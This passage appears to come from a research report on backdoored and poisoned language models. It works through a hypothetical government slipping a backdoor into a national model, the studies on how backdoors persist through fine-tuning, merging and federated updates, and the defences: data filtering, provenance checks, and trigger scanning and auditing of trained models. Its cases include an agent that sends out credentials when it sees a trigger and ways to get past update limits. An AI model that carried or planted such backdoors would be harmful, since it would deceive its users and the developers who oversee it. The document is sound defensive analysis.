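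Developers who receive a backdoored model often train it on a task unrelated to the backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, using coding agents built on three Qwen models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the tampered agents sent a file of credentials to an outside server. To simulate an unsuspecting developer, the researchers fine-tuned the agents on clean programming examples and then used reinforcement learning on other programming tasks.

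They tested an ordinary backdoor and one that they had strengthened to withstand further training. The ordinary backdoor worked in all 100 test cases before the clean training. These are the success rates afterwards:

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
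| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the largest model they had poisoned during pretraining. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was already 92.0% after instruction tuning and hardly changed in the two later stages. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger near the start of the task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but this difference of six cases in 100 could be chance.

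Their explanation starts from a single step of clean training. Let $L_b$ be the loss on the planted behaviour, which is low when the backdoor is strong. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of that loss (the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest), $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean examples, and $\eta$ the size of the step. After the step, the loss on the planted behaviour is approximately

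$$L_b' \approx L_b - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and the clean step weakens the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, the clean step strengthens it, and if they are at right angles, the step hardly affects it.

This may explain why safety training erased the backdoor in the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues. Learning to refuse harmful requests conflicts with a backdoor that complies with them, while learning to fix software bugs may not. In the three ordinary models tested by Zhan and colleagues, the product was negative at the start, but it was slightly positive in the strengthened versions. The backdoor's initial strength also mattered. When the researchers varied it and held the direction roughly constant, the weakest backdoors had a 23% success rate after fine-tuning and the strongest had up to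 95%. However, the formula covers only one small step, and the researchers caution that it doesn't predict a whole training run or the effects of reinforcement learning.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found a similar contrast over several rounds of clean fine-tuning. Existing kinds of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effect, while one designed to persist kept over 99%. Cui and colleagues report that some fine-tuning methods meant to stop a model from forgetting its earlier skills also help preserve the backdoor. One of their comparisons shows the limits of the gradient explanation, since an ordinary backdoor's effectiveness fell from 100% to 70% even though its gradient had a positive similarity of 0.20 with the clean gradient. They measured the gradients at the model's last layer rather than across all its weights,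 so the two teams' figures aren't directly comparable.

The strengthened attack by Zhan and colleagues did not need the developer's training data, but it did rely on knowing the type of task and the software around the agent, both of which a supplier could often guess. The tampering also made the model visibly worse. The untampered 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks, and inserting the ordinary backdoor reduced this to 20. Anyone who knew the original score would have noticed. A company that downloads TaruLM might have no clean version to compare it with, but it would have little reason to choose a model that performed so poorly.

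Cursor continued pretraining its base model before fine-tuning Composer 2, according to Zhan and colleagues, but these experiments left out that step. Continued clean pretraining weakened the language-switching backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues, so a backdoor might also weaken in a pipeline like Cursor's. Nobody has tested this at a comparable scale.

Work on image models raises a different problem for the buyer. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes attacks in which the backdoor stays inactive in the released model and becomes active only after someone fine-tunes it. If the same were possible in a language model, a developer who tested TaruLM before fine-tuning it and found nothing would have to test it again afterward.

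### Trying to remove an unknown backdoor

A developer who knew the trigger could train the model to ignore it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a method for when the trigger is unknown. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor. The researchers ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, using triggers that a government might plausibly choose, including the user's city, network address and language.

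Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of the experiments. In the others, the old trigger still worked at least partly or set off the new backdoor's behaviour instead. Training the model to remove the second backdoor also removed most of the original backdoors that remained. The original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs scored after this step.

The details of the second step seem to matter. The original backdoor fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the model simply to carry out the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the planted instruction. Traces of the original trigger could remain in the model's internal activity after the behaviour had gone. Huang and colleagues did not test whether later training could revive the behaviour.

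An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several together. The developer's removal method, planting a known backdoor, then erased only about 36% of the originals. The study used one model and one set of simulated tasks, and the researchers had not strengthened the backdoors to survive further training. Cleaning can also damage the model. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on 10,000 mathematical examples lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's benchmark scores and still left the attack's success rate above 50%.

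### Merging several models

Merging combines models by doing arithmetic on their weights, without further training. Someone who wants one model good at both Taruvian and medicine could merge a Taruvian model with a medical one. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) notes that merging suits people who lack the data or computing power to train a combined model, and that they typically download the models they merge from public sites.

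In the usual case, all the models come from the same base, so that each weight in one corresponds to the same weight in the others. Write $\theta_0$ for the base model's weights and $\theta_i$ for those of the $i$-th adapted model. The merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

The bracketed term is the change that the $i$-th developer made, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much of that change to keep. Averaging four models gives each change a weight of one quarter. Some recipes add the changes at full strength, with every $\lambda_i$ equal to 1, which doesn't dilute a planted change.

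Even averaging may reduce the backdoor's success rate much less than it dilutes the tampered weights. Suppose a model must choose between a planted answer and an ordinary one, and its preference is the planted answer's log probability minus the ordinary answer's. When the trigger is present, this difference is −4 in the clean base model, which gives the planted answer a probability of about 2%. Tampering adds 20, which raises the difference to +16 and the probability to nearly 100%.

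If merging four models keeps a quarter of that addition, the difference becomes −4 + 5 = +1, and the planted answer still has a 73% chance. With ten models, the difference becomes −2 and the chance falls to 12%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that scores change in proportion to the weights and that the other models don't affect the trigger. But the example shows why a strong backdoor can survive averaging even when its share is small.

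The first experiments used image classifiers. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack called BadMerging, in which one tampered model was enough to compromise the merged model. *Merge Hijacking* later tested language models. According to *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), that work covered text classification, in which a model picks from a short list of labels. A backdoor that survives merging in a classifier is weaker evidence that one would survive in a chatbot, which has to produce the planted answer word by word.

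The same paper describes MergeBackdoor, an attack in which models that each behave normally produce a backdoored model when someone merges them. Testing each model separately before the merge would miss the backdoor. However, the attack assumes that one party controls all the models, which would be hard to arrange when a stranger picks them from a public site. A government is more likely to control only one of them, and the paper identifies that situation as the one earlier work had not examined.

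### Pooling updates in federated learning

Merging usually happens once, after each developer has finished training. In federated learning, a central server combines the sites' models over many rounds and sends the result back after each one, so a site can respond to it in the next round.

Federated learning plays little part in training large language models today. Google has long used it for the much smaller models that suggest the next word on phone keyboards, but the developers of the leading chatbots are not known to train their main models this way. They gather the data in one place, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron. Research on federated learning for larger language models often concerns fine-tuning an existing model, as in *FedGraph* (2026) and *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026). The example below therefore describes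 a possible arrangement between national developers, which nobody is known to use.

Suppose 50 national developers, including TaruLM's, each train on 20,000 examples. In the standard method, federated averaging, the centre weights each site's change by its share of the examples:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k=1}^{50} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the shared model at round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the change from site $k$, $n_k$ is that site's number of examples and $n$ is the total, one million. Taruvia supplies 2% of the examples, so its change has a weight of 0.02.

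Suppose that moving the shared model one unit in a particular direction would fully plant a backdoor. Taruvia sends a change of one unit in that direction, and the other sites' changes have no effect in it. The shared model then moves only 0.02 units, which is probably too little to notice.

An oversized update can overcome this dilution. If Taruvia sends a change of 50 units, the average moves by 50 × 0.02 = 1 unit, and the backdoor is fully in place after one round. Taruvia could also overstate how many examples it has, because the centre never sees them and cannot count them. If it claimed 980,000, as many as the other 49 sites have together, its weight would rise from 2% to 50%.

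Repetition works more slowly but looks less suspicious. Let $x_t$ be how much of the one-unit change is present after round $t$. In each round, Taruvia trains towards the full change, and every other site's training undoes a fraction $r$ of what is already there. Then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.02\,(1 - x_t) - 0.98\,r\,x_t$$

If the other sites never undo any of the planted change ($r = 0$), it reaches 64% of full strength after 50 rounds and 90% after 114. If they undo 5% of it per round, it levels off at about 29%. If they undo all of it every round, it stays at 2%.

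As with pooled web pages, $r$ depends on what the other sites' data contains. It would probably be close to 0 for a backdoor tied to an arbitrary string, and higher for a false death toll that their data contradicts. If $r$ is above 0, the planted change would shrink once Taruvia stopped sending it, so the Taruvian government would have to keep taking part to maintain it.

### Limits, robust averages and privacy

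The simplest defence is a limit on the size of each update. The centre chooses a maximum size $C$ and scales down anything larger:

$$\Delta_k' = \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

With a limit of one unit, Taruvia's change of 50 becomes a change of one, and its effect on the average drops back to 0.02. A cap on each site's weight would deal with the false claim about examples. Neither rule stops Taruvia from sending a normal-sized change every time. The centre can't make the limit very small, because honest sites' changes must be large enough to teach the model something.

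Robust averaging makes the result less sensitive to extreme values. The centre can take the median of the 50 proposed changes for each weight, or discard the highest and lowest before averaging. Suppose 49 sites propose changes close to zero for some weight and Taruvia proposes a change of 50. The mean is about 1, while the median stays close to zero. Unlike a size limit, the median also blocks a modest change that only Taruvia keeps proposing.

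But a median would block honest Taruvian data for the same reason. If only one site has Taruvian text, only that site will propose large changes to the weights that handle Taruvian words. The median would treat those changes as outliers, and the shared model would learn very little Taruvian. The more unusual a region's data, the more useful it may be, and the harder it is to distinguish from tampering by looking only at the proposed changes.

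More elaborate defences look for patterns among whole updates. *FedGraph* groups updates by similarity before combining them, and reports that this reduced backdoors in federated fine-tuning while preserving performance on the main task. It also describes existing defences as limited. Its own method still needs a similarity threshold, which an honest site with an unusual language could fail to meet.

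All these checks require the centre to see individual updates, which can reveal something about the private text behind them. Private aggregation, usually known as secure aggregation, hides the individual updates. In a simple version, two sites agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If their updates are 3 and 5 and the random number is 70, they send 73 and −65. Neither message reveals the original update, but the sum is still 8. With many sites, every pair can do the same, and the centre learns only the total.

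The centre then can't see that one update was 50 times too large, and it can't calculate a median from a total. Cryptographers have designed proofs that let a site show that its hidden update is within the size limit. With these, the centre can enforce the limit again, but it still can't compare one site's update with another's. It could instead total the updates in small groups and compare the groups, but smaller groups give each site less privacy.

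A government could exploit this conflict. Taruvia could insist on private aggregation to protect its citizens' data, and the request would be reasonable whether or not it had tampered with anything. The centre would have to decide before training how much it needed to see, because it could not recover the individual updates afterwards.

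## Finding tampered data before training

A developer that gathers its training data in one place can inspect the data before using it, unlike the centre in a federated system. The main official advice on doing so is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI systems, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and it works best on data that someone already controls. For the open web, the agencies consider it impractical to prescribe exact filtering methods and call filtering at that scale "a best-effort endeavor".

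### Records of where the data came from

The agencies' first recommendation is to use reliable sources and keep a provenance record. The record should be append-only, so that people can add entries but can't alter old ones. Whoever changes the data should sign the change with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An investigator who found the false toll of 12 in a dataset could then use the record to see whether the original page contained it or a model added it when rewriting the page.

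Checking signatures reveals whether data was changed on its way to the developer, but not whether the source was dishonest from the start. The Taruvian ministry can sign its own articles, and the signatures will be genuine. Similarly, the agencies acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed labels that record a media file's origin and edits, can't show on their own whether the content is true.

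The agencies advise anyone building on another company's model to ask for a certificate that the model's training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate would not cover undetected tampering, and the Taruvian government could order TaruLM's developer to sign a false one.

Graf and colleagues also suggest using provenance within a page, though they did not test this. A developer could separate readers' comments from the main article, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and flag comments that appear between one crawl and the next. These measures would hinder an outsider who posts on other people's websites, but they wouldn't affect a newspaper that prints what the government tells it to.

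### Hashes and fixed copies

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, so a developer can compare a download $x'$ with the original $x$ by checking whether

$$H(x') = H(x)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. This matters most for datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, because the files at those addresses can change after the list comes out. The agencies warn that an attacker can buy expired addresses on such a list, in one case for as little as 60 US dollars.

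A hash check rejects every changed file, even if the change is harmless. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) tested this on a list of 3.3 million images from 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, although resizing an image is enough to change its hash. Looser hashes that ignore small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a tampered image that passes this check too.

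Tampering is hard to find in a web crawl because there is no trusted original to compare the crawl with. News pages also change for ordinary reasons, such as corrections and new advertisements.

A matching hash shows only that the data hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, so it can't detect earlier tampering. Wikipedia publishes complete copies of itself on a predictable schedule, and an editor who times a false edit well can get it into the copy before anyone reverses it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimated that an attacker could have done this to 6.5% of English articles. The figure was higher for 22 of 35 other language editions, with a maximum of 25.3%.

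Holding each English Wikipedia article for a day before finalising the copy would remove most bad edits, since editors reverse about half of them within five minutes and 90% within a day. But this depends on having honest editors who notice, and a Taruvian edition might have few editors, some of them working for the government.

### Lists of known outlets

Blocking known state outlets is simple but works poorly. Only 12.2% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated media came from known government or news sites. Those sites, which included 3,383 mainland news websites, also supplied 7.64% of all Chinese documents, so state-coordinated text was only moderately more common there than elsewhere.

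At these rates, blocking the sites would discard about 14.4 million of the full 189 million Chinese documents. It would remove about 380,000 of the 3.1 million matches, or 12.2%. Only 2.6% of the discarded documents would be matches, although others may contain state text missing from the two reference collections. These estimates are rough because the team had to leave out parts of the dataset with missing or faulty addresses. Waight and colleagues think 12.2% is probably too low, since their list may omit some outlets.

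A domain blocklist works better against an operation like Pravda, which publishes on its own sites, as long as someone keeps the list up to date and other sites don't copy the stories.

The agencies call judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". They recommend a consensus rule, under which a developer trusts an item only if it appears on many different websites. This helps against a criminal, who would have to tamper with many sites instead of one, but it works badly against a government that controls the press. If Taruvia's ministry sends out a script, forty newspapers may print the toll of 12 on the same morning, while the correct figure appears only on three websites run by exiles. The rule would then favour the false figure. To work here, it would have to count independent owners instead of websites, which requires knowing who controls each outlet.

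### Matching against known state text

Searching for the text itself, wherever it appears, finds many more documents than searching by web address. Waight and colleagues matched word sequences and found about eight times as many documents as the list of addresses would have caught. Their assistants' checks suggest that few of the matches are accidental.

The method needs a collection of state text to match against. Researchers already had one for China, but a developer concerned about Taruvia might have to begin with whatever the state news agency publishes. Waight and colleagues also tried matching against 7.2 million articles from Xinhua and nearly 90,000 transcripts from state television. Documents about football and the weather matched this wider collection more often, because state media publish a lot of ordinary news. Deleting every match would delete much of that news.

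Ordinary deduplication is a poor way to find tampered data. CulturaX still contained the 3.1 million matches after its developers removed duplicates, because most of the matching pages shared only passages with the state's articles. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, a deduplication filter did not change how many planted comments survived.

*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) compared ways of identifying reprinted news articles. It found that counting shared word sequences misses real copies when small errors in the text break up the sequences, and sometimes matches unrelated articles that overlap by chance. Neural networks did better, but their false matches were typically different articles about the same story or articles containing the same quotation. They could therefore group the minister's press release with an independent newspaper article that quotes the minister's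 figure in order to dispute it.

Word matching cannot find translated text and may miss reworded text. Graf and colleagues rewrote planted text the way developers now produce synthetic training data. The rewriting removed gibberish, but the substance of about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. A developer who plans to match known state text should therefore do so before any model rewrites the pages.

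### Statistical outliers and review by another model

A developer that doesn't know what the tampered text contains can look for documents that differ from the rest. Some tests measure unusual word frequencies, and others score how natural or well written a passage seems. These tests work well on strange text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier marked every planted document as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them.

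Another test measures how quickly a model learns each example during training. If a model learns ordinary tasks faster than planted behaviour, the tampered examples should keep a high loss for longer, and the developer can remove the examples with the highest loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught a model to refuse certain requests. Removing half the data eliminated about half the tampered examples, no better than deleting at random. The planted examples didn't stand out because refusing was easier to learn than answering. This is discouraging because evasion is one of the behaviours a censor is most likely to want.

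A reviewing model can read each example and judge whether it looks suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested such a reviewer and a word-frequency filter on older attacks before moving to harder tests. The table compares their results with those from two of the other tests.

| Filter | Planted material | Tampered items removed | Clean items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
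| Word frequency (Draganov and colleagues) | Examples with a nonsense trigger word | 100% | 0% |
| Reviewing model without knowledge of the attack (same study) | Examples with a nonsense trigger word | 100% | 6.0% |
| Word frequency, with clean data from the same source for comparison (same study) | Examples about Israeli dishes | 0% | 0% |
| Reviewing model with a description of the attack (same study) | Examples about Israeli dishes | 100% | 0% |
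| Removing the half with the highest loss (*Poison Once, Refuse Forever*) | Refusals | 48% | 50% |
| Ordinary curation filters (Graf and colleagues) | Pages with planted comments | 94.5% | 92.8% |

The result in the last row is less impressive given the final column, because curation filters discard nearly everything with a comment section, whoever wrote the comments. The filters make an attack harder but don't distinguish it from ordinary discussion.

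The reviewing model did best when the researchers told it what to look for, which a real developer can seldom do. Without that help, it wrongly flagged 7.8% of a dataset that contained no tampering, and the word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of the same dataset.

Both approaches can miss every tampered example when the examples look normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three outlier detectors and a reviewing model on a dataset with 2% tampered examples. The tampered examples read like ordinary questions and answers on the dataset's subject. Most versions of the filters found none of them.

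State news is also hard to filter out because its claims may not be unusual. If 250 of the 300 pages about Velin give the toll as 12, a filter that removes unusual claims would remove the 50 correct pages. Timing can also mislead. For AI systems already in use, the agencies suggest that abrupt changes in data or performance point to an attack and gradual ones to natural drift, but a state press that increases its output over ten years would look like drift.

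A reviewing model also learned from training data, so it may have picked up the same falsehoods. If it had learned the false toll, it would mark the correct one as an error. It also usually reads one document at a time, so it can miss a slant that comes from thousands of articles that are each accurate and unobjectionable. Running it on every document is also expensive. At 1,000 tokens per document, a billion documents would require processing a trillion tokens.

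### Tracing an answer back to its examples

Influence tracing works backwards from an answer. Suppose a developer trains a small trial model before the main run and notices that it gives the toll at Velin as 12. Retraining the model without each document in turn would show which ones mattered, but a billion documents would need a billion training runs. Influence methods estimate the result from gradients instead. In the simplest version, the influence of document $z$ on answer $y$ is

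$$I(z, y) = g_z \cdot g_y$$

where $g_z$ and $g_y$ are the gradients of the model's loss on the document and on the answer. A positive score means that a small training step on the document would make the answer more likely. More elaborate versions take account of how the rest of the training data constrains the weights.

Scoring training documents by their influence on an answer requires a suspicious answer to start from, so it won't find a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed. It can also miss repeated text. If 1,000 pages contain the same script, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although removing all of them might change the answer completely. The developer would have to group similar documents and score each group. Even then, a high score shows that the documents made the answer more likely, not that anyone tampered with them.

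*Winter Soldier* describes a narrower kind of tracing, in which a dataset's owner plants a harmless secret response and later checks whether a model has learned it. This can show that the model was trained on the dataset, but not which document caused a particular answer.

Finding tampered data before training is not routine at the scale of a web crawl. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security for language models, still treats preventing data poisoning in large pipelines as an open problem. It calls for research into verifying provenance at scale and detecting subtle tampering.

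### Looking for text that is missing

All these methods examine documents that are present, so they can't detect articles that are missing because of censorship. Most pages missing from a web crawl are missing for other reasons. Each month, Common Crawl fetches a roughly random sample of the addresses it knows, so it may not have requested a particular page. The publisher may also have blocked the crawler, put the page behind a paywall or gone out of business.

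Comparing coverage across sources can reveal gaps that these explanations don't account for. The developer takes a list of events compiled by sources the censor doesn't control, such as foreign news agencies, and counts how many pages in the corpus each source has about each event. Suppose that for Taruvian accidents with no political significance, the corpus typically contains ten Taruvian pages for every foreign one. It has 50 foreign pages about the Velin dam, so it should have about 500 Taruvian ones, but it has only 250, all giving a toll that no foreign page supports.

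One shortfall is weak evidence of tampering, because the ratio will vary from one accident to another. If it ranges from four to twenty, Velin's ratio of five is unremarkable. A consistent shortage across many embarrassing subjects, with normal coverage of harmless ones, would be much stronger evidence. Comparing subjects within each outlet also helps. If a newspaper's football reports are still in the crawl but its reports on the dam have disappeared, a general block on crawlers can't be the reason.

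The developer can also take addresses that held articles about Velin in an old crawl and request them again, to find pages that the censor removed after publication. This can't find articles that frightened journalists never wrote. The only clue to those is the comparison with foreign coverage, and foreign reporters may have ignored the event or got it wrong.

Filtering cannot restore text that censorship has kept out of the training data. The developer has to add text, perhaps from old crawls, exile newspapers or translations of foreign reports. The agencies' closest advice concerns statistical bias, where they recommend training data that represents all the information relevant to a topic. They also suggest adding enough honest data to outnumber tampered examples, provided there are few of them. A developer correcting for censorship would have to choose which outside sources to trust, and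 the Taruvian government could accuse it of introducing its own slant.

### What a very good filter would achieve

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 tampered ones, and a filter catches 95% of tampered documents while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. That would be an excellent filter by the standards of the tests above. It flags about 237 tampered documents and 10 million clean ones. The chance that a flagged document is tampered is

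$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 250}{0.95 \times 250 + 0.01 \times 999{,}999{,}750} \approx 0.000024$$

or about one in 42,000. Someone who spent a minute on each flagged document would need roughly 80 working years to read them all. The filter therefore can't tell the developer that an attack has taken place, let alone who was responsible.

The filter could still stop the attack. If the developer discards everything flagged, only about 13 tampered documents remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to produce a reliable backdoor in the largest pretraining experiment. The developer would also lose 1% of the corpus, which may be acceptable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to hazardous biology left a model's general abilities unaffected. But false alarms may not be spread evenly. If the filter works badly in Taruvian, a large part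 of the 10 million flagged documents could be Taruvian pages, and the developer might discard the few honest accounts of the dam along with the tampered ones.

Running more filters on the flagged documents could make it possible to identify the tampered ones. If a second and a third filter had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 1,000 clean documents and 214 tampered ones would be left, few enough for people to read. But real filters tend to make related mistakes because they respond to similar features of the text.

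The imaginary filter can remove a rare attack without identifying it, but it would make ordinary state propaganda easy to detect and still leave too much of it in the data. If the filter were applied to the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, with the 3.1 million matches as its targets, it would flag about 2.9 million targets and 1.9 million other documents. Because 61% of the flagged documents would be targets, the developer could easily see that the data contained propaganda. About 155,000 targets would remain after filtering.

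Both calculations assume a 95% detection rate, which may not hold if the attacker adapts. If detection fell to 50%, 125 of the 250 documents would get through, which is in the range where the backdoor might work. The attacker could also publish more documents without changing the text. With 95% detection, 5,000 tampered documents would leave 250 in the corpus, and a government with a national press could easily publish that many. Graf and colleagues point out that developers of open datasets publish their filtering tools, so an attacker can test a draft against them and revise it until it passes.

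In the hardest test here, Draganov and colleagues planted a preference that generally survived eleven defences applied to the data. Its strength depended on the share of the data they had tampered with. They conclude that developers should also audit the model after training.

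## Finding the effects in a trained model

Draganov and colleagues audited the models they had tampered with. Some of these models favoured Ronald Reagan in general, while others had a backdoor that made them favour Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan. In the simplest audit, they asked a model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and a second model judged whether something was off about its answers. This audit flagged 100% of the evaluations of models with the general preference, but also 30% of those of a clean model. It did much worse on the backdoored models, presumably because the questions didn't mention Reagan. Petri, an automated auditor in which one model questions the model being audited and another judges the conversation, barely distinguished either kind from the clean model.

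Ordinary questions can reveal a slant, so the auditor's main problem is finding a fair comparison. To expose a backdoor, the auditor has to find an input that triggers it. Tools built to find triggers don't solve the comparison problem. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that reconstructing a trigger is "fundamentally inapplicable" to poisoning that has no trigger.

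### Measuring a slant

An auditor who suspects that the global model favours the Taruvian government can ask it the same questions in Taruvian and in English and have judges compare the translated answers blind, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese. The auditor should also do this with questions on neutral subjects, because a translator or judge may prefer the answers from one language whatever the topic.

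If the language makes no difference, each pair is like a coin toss. With 144 independent pairs, the standard error of the share favouring the Taruvian answer is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{144}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4.2 percentage points. Chance alone would then produce a result between 42% and 58% about 95% of the time. A result of 80% is seven standard errors from an even split, so luck can't explain it. A result of 55% would be unremarkable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, the auditor would need roughly 780 pairs.

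If the 144 pairs are 36 questions in four wordings each, and the wordings always produce the same verdict, the auditor has only 36 independent observations and the standard error is 8.3 points.

A developer can also compare the model with the version before an update. Let $s$ be the share of pairs in which judges find the Taruvian answer more favourable. The useful quantity is how much more $s$ changed for political questions than for other questions:

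$$D = \left(s_{\text{politics}}^{\text{after}} - s_{\text{politics}}^{\text{before}}\right) - \left(s_{\text{other}}^{\text{after}} - s_{\text{other}}^{\text{before}}\right)$$

Suppose the share rises from 52% to 66% for politics and from 50% to 56% for everything else. The update has made Taruvian answers warmer in general, which accounts for 6 points of the rise for politics, and $D$ is the other 8. Because $D$ combines four uncertain shares, its standard error is about 8.3 points with 144 independent pairs per share, so the effect could easily be noise. With 1,000 pairs per share, the standard error falls to 3.2 points and the same result becomes fairly convincing. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the error further.

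Updates change many things at once, so even a convincing $D$ doesn't show which text is responsible. The developer would need a controlled training run like the Llama 2 experiment to find out. The comparison also can't detect any slant that both versions share. If ministry articles have been in every crawl since the first, there may be no earlier version trained without them.

An auditor who has already found a slant can help explain it with a memorisation probe like that of Waight and colleagues, in which the model has to finish phrases from scripted articles. Official prose is formulaic, so the model can guess some endings without having memorised them. Scripts published after the model's training data ends are a good control. If the model completes 8% of the old phrases and 1% of the new ones, guessing can't explain most of the difference.

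### Searching for a trigger

Suppose an auditor sends a model 300 random prompts and never sees the planted behaviour. If the behaviour occurs on a share $p$ of such prompts, the chance of 300 clean answers is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% for prompts drawn in the same way. But they still know very little about an untested trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, the 300 prompts had only a 0.03% chance of including it, and the backdoor might work every time the trigger appears.

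A more directed search starts with a list of likely triggers, such as the names of parties and places that ordinary Taruvians would type. Fu and colleagues measured their backdoors with pairs of prompts that had the same meaning, only one of which contained the trigger, and subtracted the false trigger rate from the attack success rate. An auditor can do the same for each candidate trigger. Without the subtraction, a model that refuses everything could appear to have a backdoor.

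Testing many names produces false alarms. Suppose the auditor tries 2,000 Taruvian names in 50 harmless prompts each, and the model normally refuses 2% of such prompts. At the usual 5% significance level, up to 100 names that trigger no backdoor would look suspicious. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the auditor should flag a name only if it produces at least eight refusals in 50. A backdoor that works 90% of the time would easily exceed that threshold. But fine-tuning can leave a weak remnant of a backdoor, as in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues. A name that raised the refusal rate only to 8% would have about a 4% chance of being flagged. With 500 prompts per name, the auditor would almost certainly catch it, but the test would take a million queries.

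Other methods try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For an image classifier, software can adjust the pixels step by step until the planted behaviour appears. This is harder with a language model because words can't be changed gradually and the auditor usually doesn't know what the planted answer is. Reconstructing a trigger is different from scanning for malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware in a model file is code that runs when someone loads the file, whereas a backdoor is behaviour the model has learned.

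A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts avoided the first difficulty by looking for the planted answer. Their scanner, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and checks whether the model continues with the same text after many ordinary prompts. A model trained to produce a fixed slogan tends to complete it once it has the first word, even without the trigger. The method would not suit a backdoor that makes the model give evasive answers in varied wording.

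Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that recovers the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and lets it write, using 510 different settings. It collects fragments that recur in the output, then gives each fragment $x$ a score:

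$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x)$$

The Greek letters are weights, and a low total is suspicious. The first term is low when the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low when the fragment makes the model's next words unusually predictable, and the third is low when the fragment makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring fragments on fresh prompts. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of a trigger often works.

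### Reading internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind computes

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that the score is high on examples of the planted behaviour and low on ordinary ones.

A probe doesn't always need examples of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, including some trained on generic contrasting pairs that gave no information about the trigger. It warns that the result may not hold for other model families. A probe also has nothing to detect until somebody sends a prompt containing the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model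 in service than for clearing one before release.

### How well these methods work

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran the TrojAI programme to develop and test detectors for backdoors, which it calls trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Research teams submitted detectors, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. But the teams had sample models to train their detectors on, so they usually knew what kind of backdoor to expect.

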